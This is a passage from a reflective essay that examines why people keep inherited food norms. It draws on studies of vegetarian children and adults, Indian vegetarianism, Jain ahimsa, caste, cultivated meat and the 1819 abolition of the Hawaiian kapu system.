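| Health | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Environment | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other or not reported | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 111 | 97 | 64 | 88 |

Among the adults, 83 per cent of independent vegetarians and 28 per cent of family vegetarians cited animals. Among the children the figures were 56 and 44 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wilks and colleagues suggest that some adults may have given their childhood decision a moral motive in hindsight. This would explain why the adult independent vegetarians cited animals more often than children who had made the decision recently.

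The two vegetarian groups did not differ significantly on any of the six traits in either study. Both groups of adult vegetarians were less speciesist than the adults who had eaten meat as children. On a scale from 1 to 7, independent vegetarians averaged 1.29, family vegetarians 1.51 and the others 2.19. Among the children, the corresponding averages were 1.85, 1.82 and 2.29.

One explanation is that a vegetarian upbringing instils concern for animals as well as the habit of not eating them. The adult family vegetarians fit this explanation better than their stated reasons suggest. Most gave a social reason, but they were asked how their vegetarianism began. A woman raised vegetarian can truthfully say that it began with her parents and still have a different reason for being vegetarian at thirty. Beth, who avoids leather but only says that her family never ate meat, would presumably have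 been counted as giving a social reason.

But the parents may not have taught this concern. Wilks and colleagues point out that being vegetarian for any reason might make people care more about animals, because people tend to adjust their values to match what they do. Or children of both kinds might already have had similar temperaments. The independent vegetarians may also have had models outside the immediate family, as the children who talked to Hussar and Harris evidently did.

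Alternatively, the groups may differ, and the studies were too weak to detect it. Wilks and colleagues planned for enough adults to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. The adult independent vegetarians scored slightly lower on speciesism and slightly higher on empathy than the family vegetarians. Both groups also scored so close to the bottom of the speciesism scale that there was little room for a difference to appear.

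Some of the scales were also unreliable. Psychologists use a coefficient to measure how consistently people answer the questions on a scale, and it should usually be at least 0.7. For recognising fearful faces it was 0.38 among adults and 0.32 among children, probably because nearly everyone got nearly every face right. The coefficient for cognitive reflection was little higher. The scales for disgust and social dominance were reliable among adults but not among children, who answered reworded versions of adult questionnaires.

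These faults don't account for the result for empathy, which the researchers measured reliably at both ages. The two groups of vegetarian children averaged 62.56 and 61.67 on a scale from 0 to 112, a difference of less than one point. A large difference in empathy between the groups is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

Recruitment is a more serious problem for the adult study. Wilks and colleagues advertised partly in online vegetarian communities, and only 7 of the 208 childhood vegetarians in their sample had gone back to meat. If many family vegetarians never cared about animals and started eating meat when they left home, they would rarely visit a vegetarian forum. The study would mostly miss them, and the family vegetarians left in the sample would look much like the independent ones. We therefore can't tell from this study whether an inherited diet is easier to give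 up than a chosen one. Recruiting this way also brought in many adults who had eaten meat as children and had since become vegetarian. Leaving them out sharpened the contrast with meat-eaters, but the two vegetarian groups still did not differ.

The researchers in the children's study had trouble finding independent vegetarians. After several years they stopped recruiting and accepted children who ate fish or, on rare occasions, meat. They also reclassified 14 children after looking at what they ate and why. For instance, a child who claimed to be an independent vegetarian but had followed a sibling became a family vegetarian. This was reasonable, but it meant that the children's reasons partly determined their group, so some of the difference in social reasons between the groups may come from the sorting.

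The children's reasons seem to matter more than how they became vegetarian. In both studies, vegetarians who cited animals were less speciesist than everyone else. A rough calculation from the published averages puts vegetarian children who gave other reasons at about 2.1 on speciesism, closer to the meat-eaters (2.3) than to the vegetarians who cited animals (1.6). The calculation doesn't include a significance test, and a child who talks about animals when asked about her diet will naturally talk about them in a questionnaire too. But it suggests that "family vegetarian" includes both children who share their parents' concern for animals and children who mainly share their diet.

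### Children who inherit meat-eating

Most children in Europe and America inherit the habit of eating meat. Adults sometimes work hard to pass it on. In *Creating Carnists*, Fischer and Fredericks (2024) describe a picnic at which a small girl picked at her hot dog while watching vegans at her table enjoy their fruit and vegetables. Her parent told her she would get no ice cream unless she ate her meat, and other adults started chanting, "Eat your meat!"

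Some children who eat meat think that eating it is wrong. Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, asked 571 Germans aged 8 to 74 how acceptable it is to eat animals. The youngest children tended to call it unacceptable, whether or not they ate meat. From about the age of ten, meat-eaters were more likely to call it acceptable than unacceptable. Their approval rose most steeply at around fourteen, and their speciesism at around seventeen. Vegetarians and vegans of all ages tended to condemn eating animals.

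The American meat-eating children in Hussar and Harris's study saw nothing wrong with a roast beef sandwich. The results may differ partly because the German question mentioned animals, while the American cards showed food. Bagus and colleagues discuss a theory that young children feel little conflict about meat because they know little about how it is produced and don't choose their own meals. As teenagers they learn more and choose more, so they have to change either their diet or their opinion, and most keep their diet. Teenagers may also pick up their friends' opinions.

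These ages are imprecise. The steepest rise, estimated at fourteen, could plausibly come anywhere from nine and a half to twenty-four. Bagus and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they compared today's children with today's adults rather than following anyone over time. They also recruited adults partly through vegetarian forums but children through ordinary schools, which probably supplied few vegetarians. The finding that diet makes no difference to young children's judgements therefore needs testing in a larger sample.

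If the pattern holds, an eight-year-old who eats sausages but thinks it wrong to eat animals may sincerely approve of eating meat by sixteen. Her approval would normally count as evidence that the norm is her own, but she may have come to approve of eating meat because she was already doing it. Someone raised vegetarian could come to approve of her diet in the same way, and this would be harder to detect because her judgement and her diet never conflicted.

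### Which habit may parents instil?

Parents can't avoid giving their children some eating habits. Critics often accuse vegetarian parents of imposing their values, and so violating what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future. Matthew Clayton, a philosopher who thinks parents should stay neutral between ideas of the good life, argues that serving meat can also violate a child's autonomy. In his view, parents may serve it as part of a balanced and varied diet, but not in order to raise a meat-eater. An obvious objection is that the child acquires a taste for meat whatever her parents intend.

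In *Corrupting the youth*, Butt argues that parents have a moral reason not to feed their children meat even if eating it is perfectly permissible. Suppose a girl is old enough at twelve to be responsible for what she eats, and at twenty she decides that eating meat is wrong. By her own standards she did wrong for eight years, partly because of a habit her parents gave her. She may even find that she likes meat too much to stop. Butt estimates that a child has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of becoming vegetarian, and he thinks parents have a special responsibility for their children's moral development. A child who has never eaten meat can start whenever she likes, and hardly anyone will think she did wrong by waiting.

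Butt sets aside the parents' interests by imagining a child raised by a robot with no tastes or traditions of its own. The robot would weigh the pleasure of meat and the risk of teasing against the risk that the child will later regret having eaten meat, and Butt thinks it would serve vegetables. Real parents may also want to share family dishes or avoid cooking twice, but he thinks these interests rarely outweigh the child's in affluent countries.

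One objection is that the argument applies to too much, since a child can come to regret almost any upbringing, including a religious one. Butt replies that religious parents have serious moral reasons on both sides, while meat-eating parents give up little by leaving meat out. He accepts that the argument extends in some degree to eggs and milk, and perhaps to clothes from sweatshops. A meatless childhood may also leave the question less open than he supposes. If people's judgements tend to follow their diets, as the German results suggest, a child who has never eaten meat may be more likely to conclude that eating it is wrong. Her parents would then have influenced the judgement they meant to leave to her.

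Fischer and Fredericks argue that raising children to eat meat puts their moral development at risk. They cite research that links a belief in human superiority over animals to prejudice against other people. In one experiment, people who read about animals' similarities to humans then showed less prejudice against immigrants. Fischer and Fredericks consider the objection that if this risk is serious, adults shouldn't eat meat either, and if it is trivial, parents may ignore it. They reply that parents may take risks for themselves that they may not take for their children, which seems right. But the experiment is weak evidence about diet, because it changed what people read about animals and not what they ate. A parent who serves ham could still teach a child how clever pigs are.

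Hohl and Martin (2025), in *Let Them Eat Plants!*, base their argument on harm to others rather than the child's own interests. Most parents already teach children not to pull a dog's tail or throw rocks at cows, because it is wrong to hurt animals needlessly. They argue that most farming breaks the same rule. An adult may be able to find out which farms treat their animals well, but a four-year-old can't tell one farm's sausage from another's. Hohl and Martin conclude that parents should teach her to eat plants as a rule of thumb, just as they teach her not to lie before she can understand the exceptions, and that they should explain the rule and follow it in front of her.

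Hohl and Martin add an argument from climate change. An ordinary diet with meat produces over 1.7 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and they cite an estimate that each person's total emissions should be no more than 2.3 tonnes by 2030. The climate argument supports a mostly plant-based diet but allows a little chicken, which their argument about animals would usually rule out.

Both arguments face the objection that one family's shopping makes no difference to how many animals suffer or how much the planet warms. Hohl and Martin answer that individual choices can influence other people and make political action easier. They also list several theories on which buyers share responsibility for harm they could not have prevented alone. In the argument about animals, they assume that some such theory works but don't defend one. A parent who thinks no such theory works can reject that argument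 while agreeing with everything they say about farms.

They expect the rule of thumb to be enough only until a child is about eight. After that, parents can discuss exceptions with her, such as beef from a neighbour who treats his cattle well. A child who has learned only a habit will refuse this beef like any other, while one who has understood her parents' reason may still refuse it but should want to know how the cow lived.

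## Vegetarianism in India: purity, tradition and concern for animals

In much of India, a child raised vegetarian has many neighbours who also avoid meat, whereas in America she would usually live among people who eat it. Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) reports that 39 per cent of Indian adults call themselves vegetarian, and another 42 per cent avoid certain meats or eat none on certain days. Most Indian vegetarians come from vegetarian families, so India is a good place to ask why people keep an inherited rule against meat.

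Vegetarianism in India varies greatly by religion. In Pew's survey, 92 per cent of Jains, 59 per cent of Sikhs and 44 per cent of Hindus said they were vegetarian, compared with 10 per cent of Christians and 8 per cent of Muslims. Region matters as much, since 71 per cent of Hindus in the north said they were vegetarian but only 18 per cent in the east. Caste matters less than outsiders often assume. Among Hindus, 53 per cent of those in the General Category, which includes the higher castes, said they were vegetarian, as did 40 per cent of those from lower castes and tribes.

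These figures are probably too high. Pew let people decide what "vegetarian" meant, while the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 asked people aged 15 to 49 what they ate. According to Data For India's *Meat consumption in India*, about 80 per cent of them ate meat, fish or eggs, as did a little over three-quarters of the Hindus. Part of the gap arises because this figure includes people who eat eggs but no meat or fish. Natrajan and Jacob (2018) compared three older surveys in *‘Provincialising’ Vegetarianism* and suspected that meat-eaters also hide their diet from interviewers because vegetarianism has prestige. One of these surveys found that only about two-thirds of people were vegetarian even among Brahmins, the priestly castes.

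Men eat meat more often than women, even among Jains. ThePrint's *Nearly 15% Jain men, over 4% Jain women eat non-veg* uses figures from the same health survey. Jain sons and daughters presumably learn the same rule at home, so upbringing alone can't explain who keeps it.

### What Indian vegetarians care about

*Compassion and contamination. Cultural differences in vegetarianism* (Ruby, Heine and colleagues, 2013) examines whether Indian vegetarians avoid meat for the same reasons as Western ones. The first study surveyed 159 Americans of European descent and 113 Indians online. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how much animal welfare mattered to them in choosing food. American vegetarians averaged 3.34 and American omnivores 2.50. Indian vegetarians averaged 3.07 and Indian omnivores 2.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a longer questionnaire about zoos, circuses and other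 uses of animals, American vegetarians scored 80 and American omnivores 64, while Indian vegetarians scored 65 and Indian omnivores 62. American vegetarians also cared much more than American omnivores about the effect of their food on the environment, but the two Indian groups were almost identical.

The second study looked for beliefs and values that do set Indian vegetarians apart. Its 828 participants included Americans, Canadians, Indians recruited online, and Indians at a small university in the southern state of Karnataka. They rated four statements about meat and pollution, such as "Eating meat is spiritually polluting", from −4 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). They also rated, from 1 to 6, how relevant various considerations were when they judged right and wrong. Each cell gives the average for omnivores, then for vegetarians.

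| | Americans | Indians online | Indians in Karnataka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat pollutes | −3.16, −1.41 | −1.76, 1.34 | −2.61, 2.69 |
| Purity | 3.60, 3.13 | 3.85, 4.38 | 3.21, 5.32 |
| Authority and tradition | 3.45, 3.00 | 3.82, 4.24 | 3.20, 5.16 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 3.67, 3.74 | 3.88, 4.39 | 3.50, 5.23 |
| Harm | 4.88, 5.29 | 4.12, 5.04 | 3.44, 5.39 |
| Fairness | 4.47, 4.98 | 4.05, 4.64 | 3.92, 5.22 |

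Indian vegetarians gave purity, authority and loyalty more weight than Indian omnivores did. American vegetarians gave authority slightly less weight than American omnivores did, though that difference could be due to chance. The only difference between Canadian vegetarians and omnivores was that the vegetarians were less sure that meat doesn't pollute.

The American results rest on very few vegetarians, 14 in the first study and 21 in the second. All the questions were in English, and the answers were self-reported. About a fifth of the Karnataka group and a quarter of the Indians surveyed online were Christian or Muslim. They were probably mostly omnivores, so some of the difference between vegetarians and omnivores may be due to religion rather than diet.

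Indian vegetarians rated animal welfare at about three out of four, and Indian omnivores rated it nearly as high. This small gap doesn't mean that the vegetarians are indifferent to animals, since both groups may care about them. Ruby and colleagues also note that a larger sample might have revealed small but real differences.

Indian vegetarians gave harm much more weight than Indian omnivores did, which Ruby and colleagues had not expected, and in Karnataka the vegetarians rated it slightly above purity. Ruby and colleagues suggest that this concern may extend only to humans, since their first study found so little difference between vegetarians and omnivores in concern for animals. But that study included only Indians recruited online, and in the second study the online vegetarians differed from omnivores less than half as much as those in Karnataka did. The researchers did not ask the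 Karnataka participants about animals. The vegetarians there also scored at least 1.3 points above the omnivores on all five considerations, so they may take morality more seriously in general or tend to choose higher numbers.

Attitudes may also have changed since 2013. Faunalytics (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 adults in which animal rights, as a motive for going vegan, appealed most to people aged 18 to 24, at 59 per cent.

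Suppose, though, that the averages are right and a typical Indian vegetarian thinks mainly of purity and tradition. A researcher who asked her only about animals might conclude that she has no reason for avoiding meat and is copying her parents. But she has a reason he didn't expect, and if he asked about purity, she could explain why she avoids meat and perhaps other things too.

Tradition is a more awkward reason than purity, because someone who is merely imitating would also say "we have always done this." The difference is whether the person thinks she ought to follow the tradition. A woman who believes she owes it to her parents to keep their customs has a reason, although it has nothing to do with meat. Gandhi's vow gave him a reason of this kind. Some people surely just copy those around them. In Ruby's dissertation, *Compassion and convention*, how much of an animal their friends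 and family ate strongly predicted whether Indians were willing to eat it. Imitation could explain this, but families also share beliefs, and the correlation doesn't show which is responsible.

### Is purity a moral reason?

On Pollo's account, someone who avoids meat purely to stay clean isn't a moral vegetarian, because her reasons leave out the lives and suffering of animals. The anthropologist Richard Shweder would disagree. He and his colleagues distinguished three kinds of moral concern. An ethic of autonomy deals with harm, rights and fairness, an ethic of community with duty and loyalty, and an ethic of divinity with purity and a sacred order. The considerations in the table above come from a later theory that builds on this scheme. In Shweder's view, psychologists who confine morality to harm and rights mistake one of these ethics for all of morality. A woman who believes she carries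 something divine within her may see keeping her body clean as a duty, and think that people who neglect it are doing wrong.

Turiel defines morality by welfare, justice and rights. When people seem to moralise purity, he looks for an underlying belief about harm, as he did with the son in Bhubaneswar who ate chicken. The questionnaire on pollution partly supports him. It includes the statements that killing and eating animals makes people more aggressive and violent, and that meat changes a person's personality for the worse. Anyone who agrees with these is worried about harm, although she may be mistaken about what meat does.

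The statement that meat is spiritually polluting is harder for Turiel to explain. He can say that pollution is harm to the soul, but if any stain counts as harm, the definition covers almost any rule. It would help to ask a vegetarian whether eating meat would still be wrong if it did nothing to her character, her health or her soul. If she says yes, purity is a reason in its own right for her; otherwise, Turiel has described her correctly. Ruby and colleagues didn't ask this, and the answer may vary between religions. Levine and Rottman (2019) found that Mormon and Muslim participants treated their religious norms as moral, while Jewish participants did not.

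The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to whether a norm is a person's own, because a woman can stand by her belief in purity as firmly as Anna stands by hers about farms.

### Non-harming among the Jains

Jains seem the clearest case of Indians who avoid meat for the sake of animals, since their central principle is *ahimsa*, or non-harming. Two-thirds of the Jains in a Pew Research Center survey also avoid root vegetables, because pulling up a root destroys the whole plant and Jain teaching regards this as violence. (The figure is rough, since Pew interviewed only 109 Jains.) Extending the restriction from meat to root vegetables is what one would expect if Jains were following a principle rather than a routine. But a Jain child usually inherits both restrictions together, so her ancestors may have worked out the extension rather than the child herself.

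People disagree about whom non-harming is meant to protect. According to Jain doctrine, every living thing has a soul, and violence makes karma, a kind of fine matter, stick to the soul of whoever commits it, which keeps that soul in the cycle of rebirth. The rule can therefore be read as self-protection, in which a Jain spares a goat to keep her own soul clean and the benefit to the goat is incidental. But Jain scriptures also appeal to the fact that all creatures want to live and hate pain, which suggests that violence stains the soul because of what it does to the victim.

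If a Jain only needs to keep her own soul clean, she can walk past someone who is about to kill a goat, but if the goat's life matters in itself, she has some reason to save it. Jain practice supports both readings. Monks and nuns withdraw from ordinary life and sweep the ground before they sit to avoid crushing insects. For centuries, lay Jains have paid for shelters for old and sick animals.

The contrast between concern for oneself and concern for animals can be exaggerated, however. A man who won't cheat his customers because he doesn't want to be a cheat is thinking about himself, but he would have nothing to worry about if cheating didn't wrong them. Similarly, a Jain who fears for her soul has to attend to what hurts other creatures, because hurting them endangers her soul. Her motive may differ from that of a Jain who pities animals, but both should change what they eat when they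 learn that some food involves more killing than they had thought.

### A mark of rank

B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and came from a caste that others treated as untouchable, thought that Brahmin vegetarianism had little to do with animals or purity. In *Why did the Brahmins become vegetarian*, an extract from his 1948 book, he points out that Brahmins had eaten beef for generations before they gave it up, and eventually gave up all meat. He thought they were competing with Buddhism and wanted to outdo the Buddhists.

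Ambedkar connected this to the origin of untouchability. SabrangIndia's *Read what Ambedkar wrote on why Brahmins started worshipping the cow* sets out his theory of the "Broken Men", remnants of defeated tribes who became Buddhists and didn't return to Brahmanism when it triumphed. Ambedkar thought the Brahmins made them untouchable out of contempt for Buddhists and because the Broken Men still ate beef. On this account, giving up meat raised the Brahmins' status and gave them grounds to despise the Broken Men.

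Historians widely accept that Brahmins in ancient India ate beef, since early texts describe cattle sacrifice. The rest of the theory is more speculative. Its account of the Broken Men rests on assumptions about wars that left little record, and ideals of non-violence among Brahmin ascetics could have spread without any contest with Buddhism. In a comment on *Beef, Brahmins, and Broken Men*, the annotated edition, the historian Uma Chakravarti calls the argument "moving and completely original", but she doesn't judge whether the events took place.

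There is better evidence that vegetarianism marks rank today. SabrangIndia's *In charts* describes what the sociologist M. N. Srinivas called Sanskritisation, in which a lower caste adopts the food rules and rituals of higher castes in the hope of rising. A caste that gives up mutton for this reason is imitating Brahmins without sharing their reason for the rule. Its members' grandchildren may hear only that meat is unclean, and sincerely believe it. They would then have made the rule their own, even though their grandparents copied it to gain status.

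Even if Ambedkar's account is correct, it therefore doesn't settle why a Brahmin woman refuses meat now. Assuming she has the same motive as her ancestors would be a version of the genetic fallacy. But the account does raise a doubt about her stated reason. If she says she refuses meat for the sake of purity, and the meat-eaters she thinks impure are mostly people of lower caste, she may care more about rank than she realises. Even if purity does move her, it is still an open question whether a norm that brands other people as unclean is worth keeping.

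### Following a rule and approving of it

Many Hindus who eat chicken won't eat beef. Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, interviewed 100 Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15 about such rules. The children lived in Gujarat, which has a history of violence between Hindus and Muslims. Some went to a mixed school and others to a Hindu one. The interviewers described, for example, a Muslim boy called Masood who ate beef, and asked whether this was okay, why, and how serious it was.

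Most Hindu children thought that Muslims could eat beef. UC Santa Cruz's *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds* reports that almost none of the children wanted Muslims to follow Hindu rules, although at least half thought Muslims should follow Muslim ones. But ninety-five per cent said it wasn't okay to hit people, whatever their religion, and most thought hitting would be wrong even if a god allowed it.

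These answers resemble those of the American vegetarian children, who condemned someone for eating meat only if they had committed to avoiding it. In India, belonging to a religion seems to serve as that commitment. A Hindu child who avoided beef because slaughter hurts cows would have reason to object to Masood's lunch too, so accepting it suggests that the child is thinking about what Hindus do. But the child may just have learned not to criticise classmates' religion. Cows are also sacred to Hindus in a way that goats and chickens are not, so the child might answer differently about meat in general.

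The interviews in Gujarat were about whom a rule binds. In interviews published in 2024, psychologists also asked 97 Hindu and Muslim children in India, aged 9 to 14, who had made each rule, whether it was a good one, whether anyone could change it and whether somebody should. Children who thought less of a rule were more likely to want it changed. Whether they thought anyone could change it depended on who they believed had made it.

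A child can therefore believe that no human can change a food rule and still wish it were different. She might keep it, and scold her brother for breaking it, without approving of it. She accepts the rule in Hart's sense, but it isn't yet an internalised value. An interviewer couldn't tell this from what she eats or from her scolding, and would have to ask her what she thinks of the rule.

### Meat without slaughter

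Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, would test vegetarians' motives much as the spoiled pellets tested the rats', because it removes the slaughter but keeps the flesh. Some Indians already reason about eggs in this way. In a survey of 432 residents of Vadodara, Gujarat, 95 per cent counted eggs as non-vegetarian, according to Faunalytics' *Unpacking Animal-Based Food Transitions In India*. But some said that unfertilised eggs could be acceptable because eating them takes no future life. Only 45 per cent of the residents agreed that killing animals is morally wrong, so slaughter may not be the main concern for many people in the city.

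*Dairy, Plant, and Novel Proteins* reports that in Wilks and Phillips's survey of Americans, vegetarians and vegans were more likely than omnivores to agree that cultivated meat could do good, but less willing to try it. In *The Heat about Cultured Meat in Poland*, a 2023 survey, 54 per cent of respondents said they would buy it, and meat-eaters were more willing than others.

There is less evidence from India. FoodNavigator-Asia's *‘India is ready for cultivated meat’* (2025) cites a survey by the Good Food Institute India, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. About 56 per cent of consumers said they were very or extremely likely to buy cultivated meat regularly, but this figure combines vegetarians and meat-eaters. Faunalytics' *The Market Potential Of Meat Alternatives In India* describes another survey, in which 35 per cent of participants were vegetarian. The survey grouped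 participants by the foods they preferred, and the group with the most vegetarians strongly preferred chickpeas.

These vegetarians are not necessarily acting from habit when they refuse meat produced without slaughter. Preferring chickpeas is a good reason to eat them, and a man who gave up smoking for fear of cancer has no duty to start again if somebody invents a safe cigarette. People also refuse cultivated meat for reasons unrelated to slaughter. Among the young adults in *Beyond Food Neophobia*, the most common reason was that it seemed unhealthy. Others feel disgust, which *Cultured meat in the European Union* describes as a partly moral reaction that may fade as the product becomes familiar.

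Some vegetarians will also doubt that cultivated meat avoids harming animals, because the original cells come from an animal and early producers grew them in serum from the blood of unborn calves. Jain teaching has long forbidden even the flesh of an animal that died naturally, on the ground that tiny living beings breed in it, and a Jain who believes this could easily extend the objection to flesh grown in a tank.

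Cultivated meat is a poor test for a vegetarian who cares about purity, because it removes the slaughter, which was never her particular objection, and is still flesh. A better test would be to offer her a lentil curry from a pan that had just held mutton. Someone who avoids meat only for the animals' sake could eat it, since no animal dies for the curry, while someone who fears pollution should refuse. If they were offered leather sandals, the first might well refuse and the second accept. A person who avoids meat only out of habit would probably eat the curry without asking about the pan.

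Pew's survey included a question similar to the one about the curry. Only 39 per cent of Hindu vegetarians and 11 per cent of Jain vegetarians said they would eat at the home of a friend or neighbour who wasn't vegetarian. Many of the others must have concerns besides animals, since accepting a friend's rice and lentils kills nothing. They may fear pollution, doubt that the food is really free of meat, or not want to eat with people of lower rank. Among Hindu vegetarians in the south, 67 per cent said they would eat there, so people who keep the same diet can disagree widely about what it requires.

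## The Hawaiian taboos and the loss of a norm's reasons

Until 1819, Hawaiian men and women had to eat apart, and women could not eat pork, bananas or various other foods. These rules belonged to the *kapu* system, a code that governed religion, politics, rank and daily life. *Kapu* is the Hawaiian form of the Polynesian word that English borrowed as "taboo", and it means both "forbidden" and "sacred". Until his death, King Kamehameha I, who united the islands, had people executed for breaking the code.

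His son abolished the code about six months later. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took how easily it fell as a sign that Hawaiians no longer understood their own rules. If he was right, a whole society was like the woman who scolds her cousins for eating chicken but has never wondered what is wrong with it.

### The feast at Kailua

Kamehameha died in May 1819. Rhodes and Greene describe the aftermath in *Pu'ukohola Heiau*, a history for the US National Park Service. Kamehameha's son Liholiho became Kamehameha II but had to share power. Kaʻahumanu, the old king's favourite wife, declared herself regent. Kekuaokalani, a nephew, had charge of the war god and shared responsibility for the temples. By custom, people broke the taboos freely while they mourned a king, and the heir restored them when he returned from ten days of seclusion. Liholiho did not restore them when he returned. He then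 went away again until October, probably to put off several decisions, including whether to restore the taboos.

Kaʻahumanu meanwhile prepared to end the system for good. She had the support of Keōpūolani, Liholiho's mother and the highest-ranking woman in the ruling family; Kalanimoku, the chief minister; and Hewahewa, the high priest. Liholiho knew what she wanted, and he returned slowly to the town of Kailua, feasting and drinking on the way. At the meal to welcome him, men and women had separate tables as usual. He told his attendants to carry forbidden food to the women's table, then sat down there and ate. Several chiefs did the same once they saw that the most important people approved.

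Liholiho then ordered temples and images destroyed throughout the kingdom. Francisco Marin, a Spaniard living on Oʻahu, wrote in his journal for 7 November that all the women had eaten pork that day and that "they burnt all the churches on the island".

### MacIntyre on rules that outlive their reasons

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) approaches the taboos through Captain Cook's third voyage, some forty years before their abolition in 1819. Cook's sailors thought Polynesians lax about sex, and were astonished that they strictly forbade men and women to eat together. When the sailors asked why, people told them that it was taboo, but could tell them little about what that meant. MacIntyre points out that the word can't simply have meant "forbidden", because people offered it as a reason for forbidding something. He suggests that the Polynesians couldn't explain the word because they didn't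 really understand it. He admits that this is speculative, but thinks the ease with which the taboos were abolished supports it.

MacIntyre draws on the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas to explain how people could end up using a word they didn't understand. A taboo begins as part of a set of beliefs that makes sense of it. Douglas argued, for example, that the prohibitions in Deuteronomy presuppose a particular picture of the world and way of classifying what is in it. Later, people abandon those beliefs and eventually forget them, but they keep the rule, which now looks arbitrary. Unless the rule soon acquires a new basis, people will disagree about what it means, and nobody will be able to justify it. A ruler can then abolish it. MacIntyre thinks Kamehameha II did this and left a moral vacuum that New England missionaries filled all too quickly.

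A vegetarian family could go through the same stages. The grandmother believes that meat pollutes the soul. Her daughter stops believing in souls but still cooks as her mother did. The granddaughter has never heard that meat pollutes the soul and knows only that her family doesn't eat it, so she can't explain to a friend why she won't eat a ham sandwich.

MacIntyre thinks that words such as "good", "right" and "obligatory" have a similar history. Moral duties once made sense as the laws of God, and moral goals as part of an account of human nature and its purpose. Many people gave up these beliefs but kept the vocabulary, and philosophers have been trying to work out what it means ever since. MacIntyre makes fun of them by imagining Polynesian colleagues. One says that "taboo" names a property that isn't part of the natural world. Another says that "this is taboo" expresses the speaker's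 disapproval and asks others to share it. A third takes it to be a command that applies to everyone. Their debate is pointless because all three assume that the taboos make sense as they stand, when the true account would be a history of how they stopped making sense.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* summarises MacIntyre's diagnosis of modern society as a "culture of emotivism". In such a culture, people use moral language to manipulate one another's attitudes and choices, and talk about objective right and wrong to hide that their choices are arbitrary.

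If MacIntyre is right, Anna is worse off than she seems. She can explain what happens to animals on farms, but the word "wrong", which she uses to condemn it, has lost its original basis. Yet she can also describe what is bad about the farm for the pig, and that reason doesn't obviously depend on divine law or a theory of human purpose. Modern morality hasn't collapsed easily, either, since many people who lose their faith still think cruelty is wrong. If the quick end of the taboos is evidence that they had lost their reasons, the survival of the rule against cruelty should be some evidence that there are still reasons for it, old or new. MacIntyre could reply that people keep such rules alive by habit and rhetoric. But in that case, a rule's survival or collapse is weak evidence of whether people understand it, and the end of the taboos in 1819 gives his argument little support.

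### Reasons that islanders gave

The sailors' failure to get an explanation doesn't show that there wasn't one. They presumably knew little of the local languages, and a short answer can sound empty to someone who doesn't share the beliefs behind it. If a Polynesian visitor to London had asked why the shops were shut, a shopkeeper might have said that it was the Sabbath and, when asked what that meant, that it was a holy day. The visitor could have wrongly concluded that Londoners didn't understand the word.

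Even long residence did not always help outsiders understand taboo. *Taboos And Totems* (2020) quotes Herman Melville's account of the Typee valley in the Marquesas, another Polynesian island group, where he saw the effects of taboo every hour without understanding it. He had also met people who had lived in the Pacific for years and knew the language fairly well, but couldn't explain satisfactorily how the system worked. Melville described the system as strange and complex, which suggests that he thought there was something to understand, and he didn't conclude that the islanders were equally confused.

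Some Hawaiians did explain the eating taboo. Images of Old Hawaiʻi, a local history site, quotes two reasons from the Hawaiian historian Samuel Kamakau. People believed that a ruler who failed to proclaim the taboo would not rule for long. The taboo also separated what everyone could use from what belonged to the gods. Kamakau adds that fear of being killed by the food was not why people kept the taboo. The second reason fits Rhodes and Greene's explanation that Hawaiians regarded some of the forbidden foods as forms of the male gods and offered others to those gods in sacrifice. The foods were therefore forbidden for a reason, even if outsiders couldn't see what they had in common.

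Kamakau wrote decades after the abolition, so he may have made the old system seem tidier than it was. But one of Liholiho's attendants, John Papa ʻĪʻī, recalled giving a reason at the time. According to the Punahou Bulletin's *Ending the Kapu*, he wept in front of the king when men and women began to eat together, and warned him that they must stop or god would be angry with them. He had been brought up to keep the taboo, but he was not merely copying other people, because by then the king himself was breaking it.

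These men don't speak for everyone. Historians know much more about what chiefs, priests and courtiers thought than about what a farmer's wife would have said about the taboo on bananas if she could have spoken freely. She may have kept it only because she was afraid of being killed.

### Why the taboos fell

The people who ended the taboos had interests of their own. Kaʻahumanu could not enter the temples, so she could not rule effectively if men settled serious political questions there. Kalanimoku was not a chief of the highest rank and would lose little if others lost their privileges. The missionary William Ellis thought Liholiho wanted to weaken the priests, spend less on supporting them, and perhaps improve the position of women. Hewahewa's motive is harder to explain, because he was abolishing his own office. Rhodes and Greene report the view that he had become convinced the religion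 was inconsistent, though he may also have been a rival of Kekuaokalani.

None of this settles whether the taboos should have been abolished. A rule under which a woman could be killed for eating the wrong food is hard to justify, even if Kaʻahumanu wanted only power. But these interests weaken MacIntyre's argument, because they offer another explanation of why the taboos were abolished so easily. The king, the regent and the high priest all wanted them gone, and Rhodes and Greene think the revolution succeeded mainly for that reason. With those three against it, even a rule that everybody understood might have been abolished.

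Some Hawaiians fought to keep the old order. Kekuaokalani gathered priests, courtiers and chiefs of middle rank, and demanded that Liholiho withdraw his orders against the priesthood, allow people to rebuild the temples, and dismiss Kaʻahumanu and Kalanimoku. Liholiho refused. In December his better-armed forces defeated the rebels at Kuamoʻo, where Kekuaokalani and his wife Manono both died. David Kalākaua, a later king whom Young quotes in Images of Old Hawaiʻi, described smaller risings at Waimea and one or two other places. MacIntyre was therefore wrong to say that the abolition had no social consequences to speak of.

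People did not give up the old gods at once, either. They hid images, and a few years later a royal party found more than a hundred in mountain caves and burned them. In 1826 missionaries were still complaining that multitudes worshipped in secret. Many Hawaiians went on honouring household gods, ancestral spirits and Pele, the goddess of volcanoes. William Davenport suggests that these had always mattered more to most people, because worshipping the main gods was largely a privilege of the chiefs. This gives MacIntyre some support, since the practices that made sense in ordinary people's lives lasted longest, although the eating taboo was also part of ordinary life and did not last.

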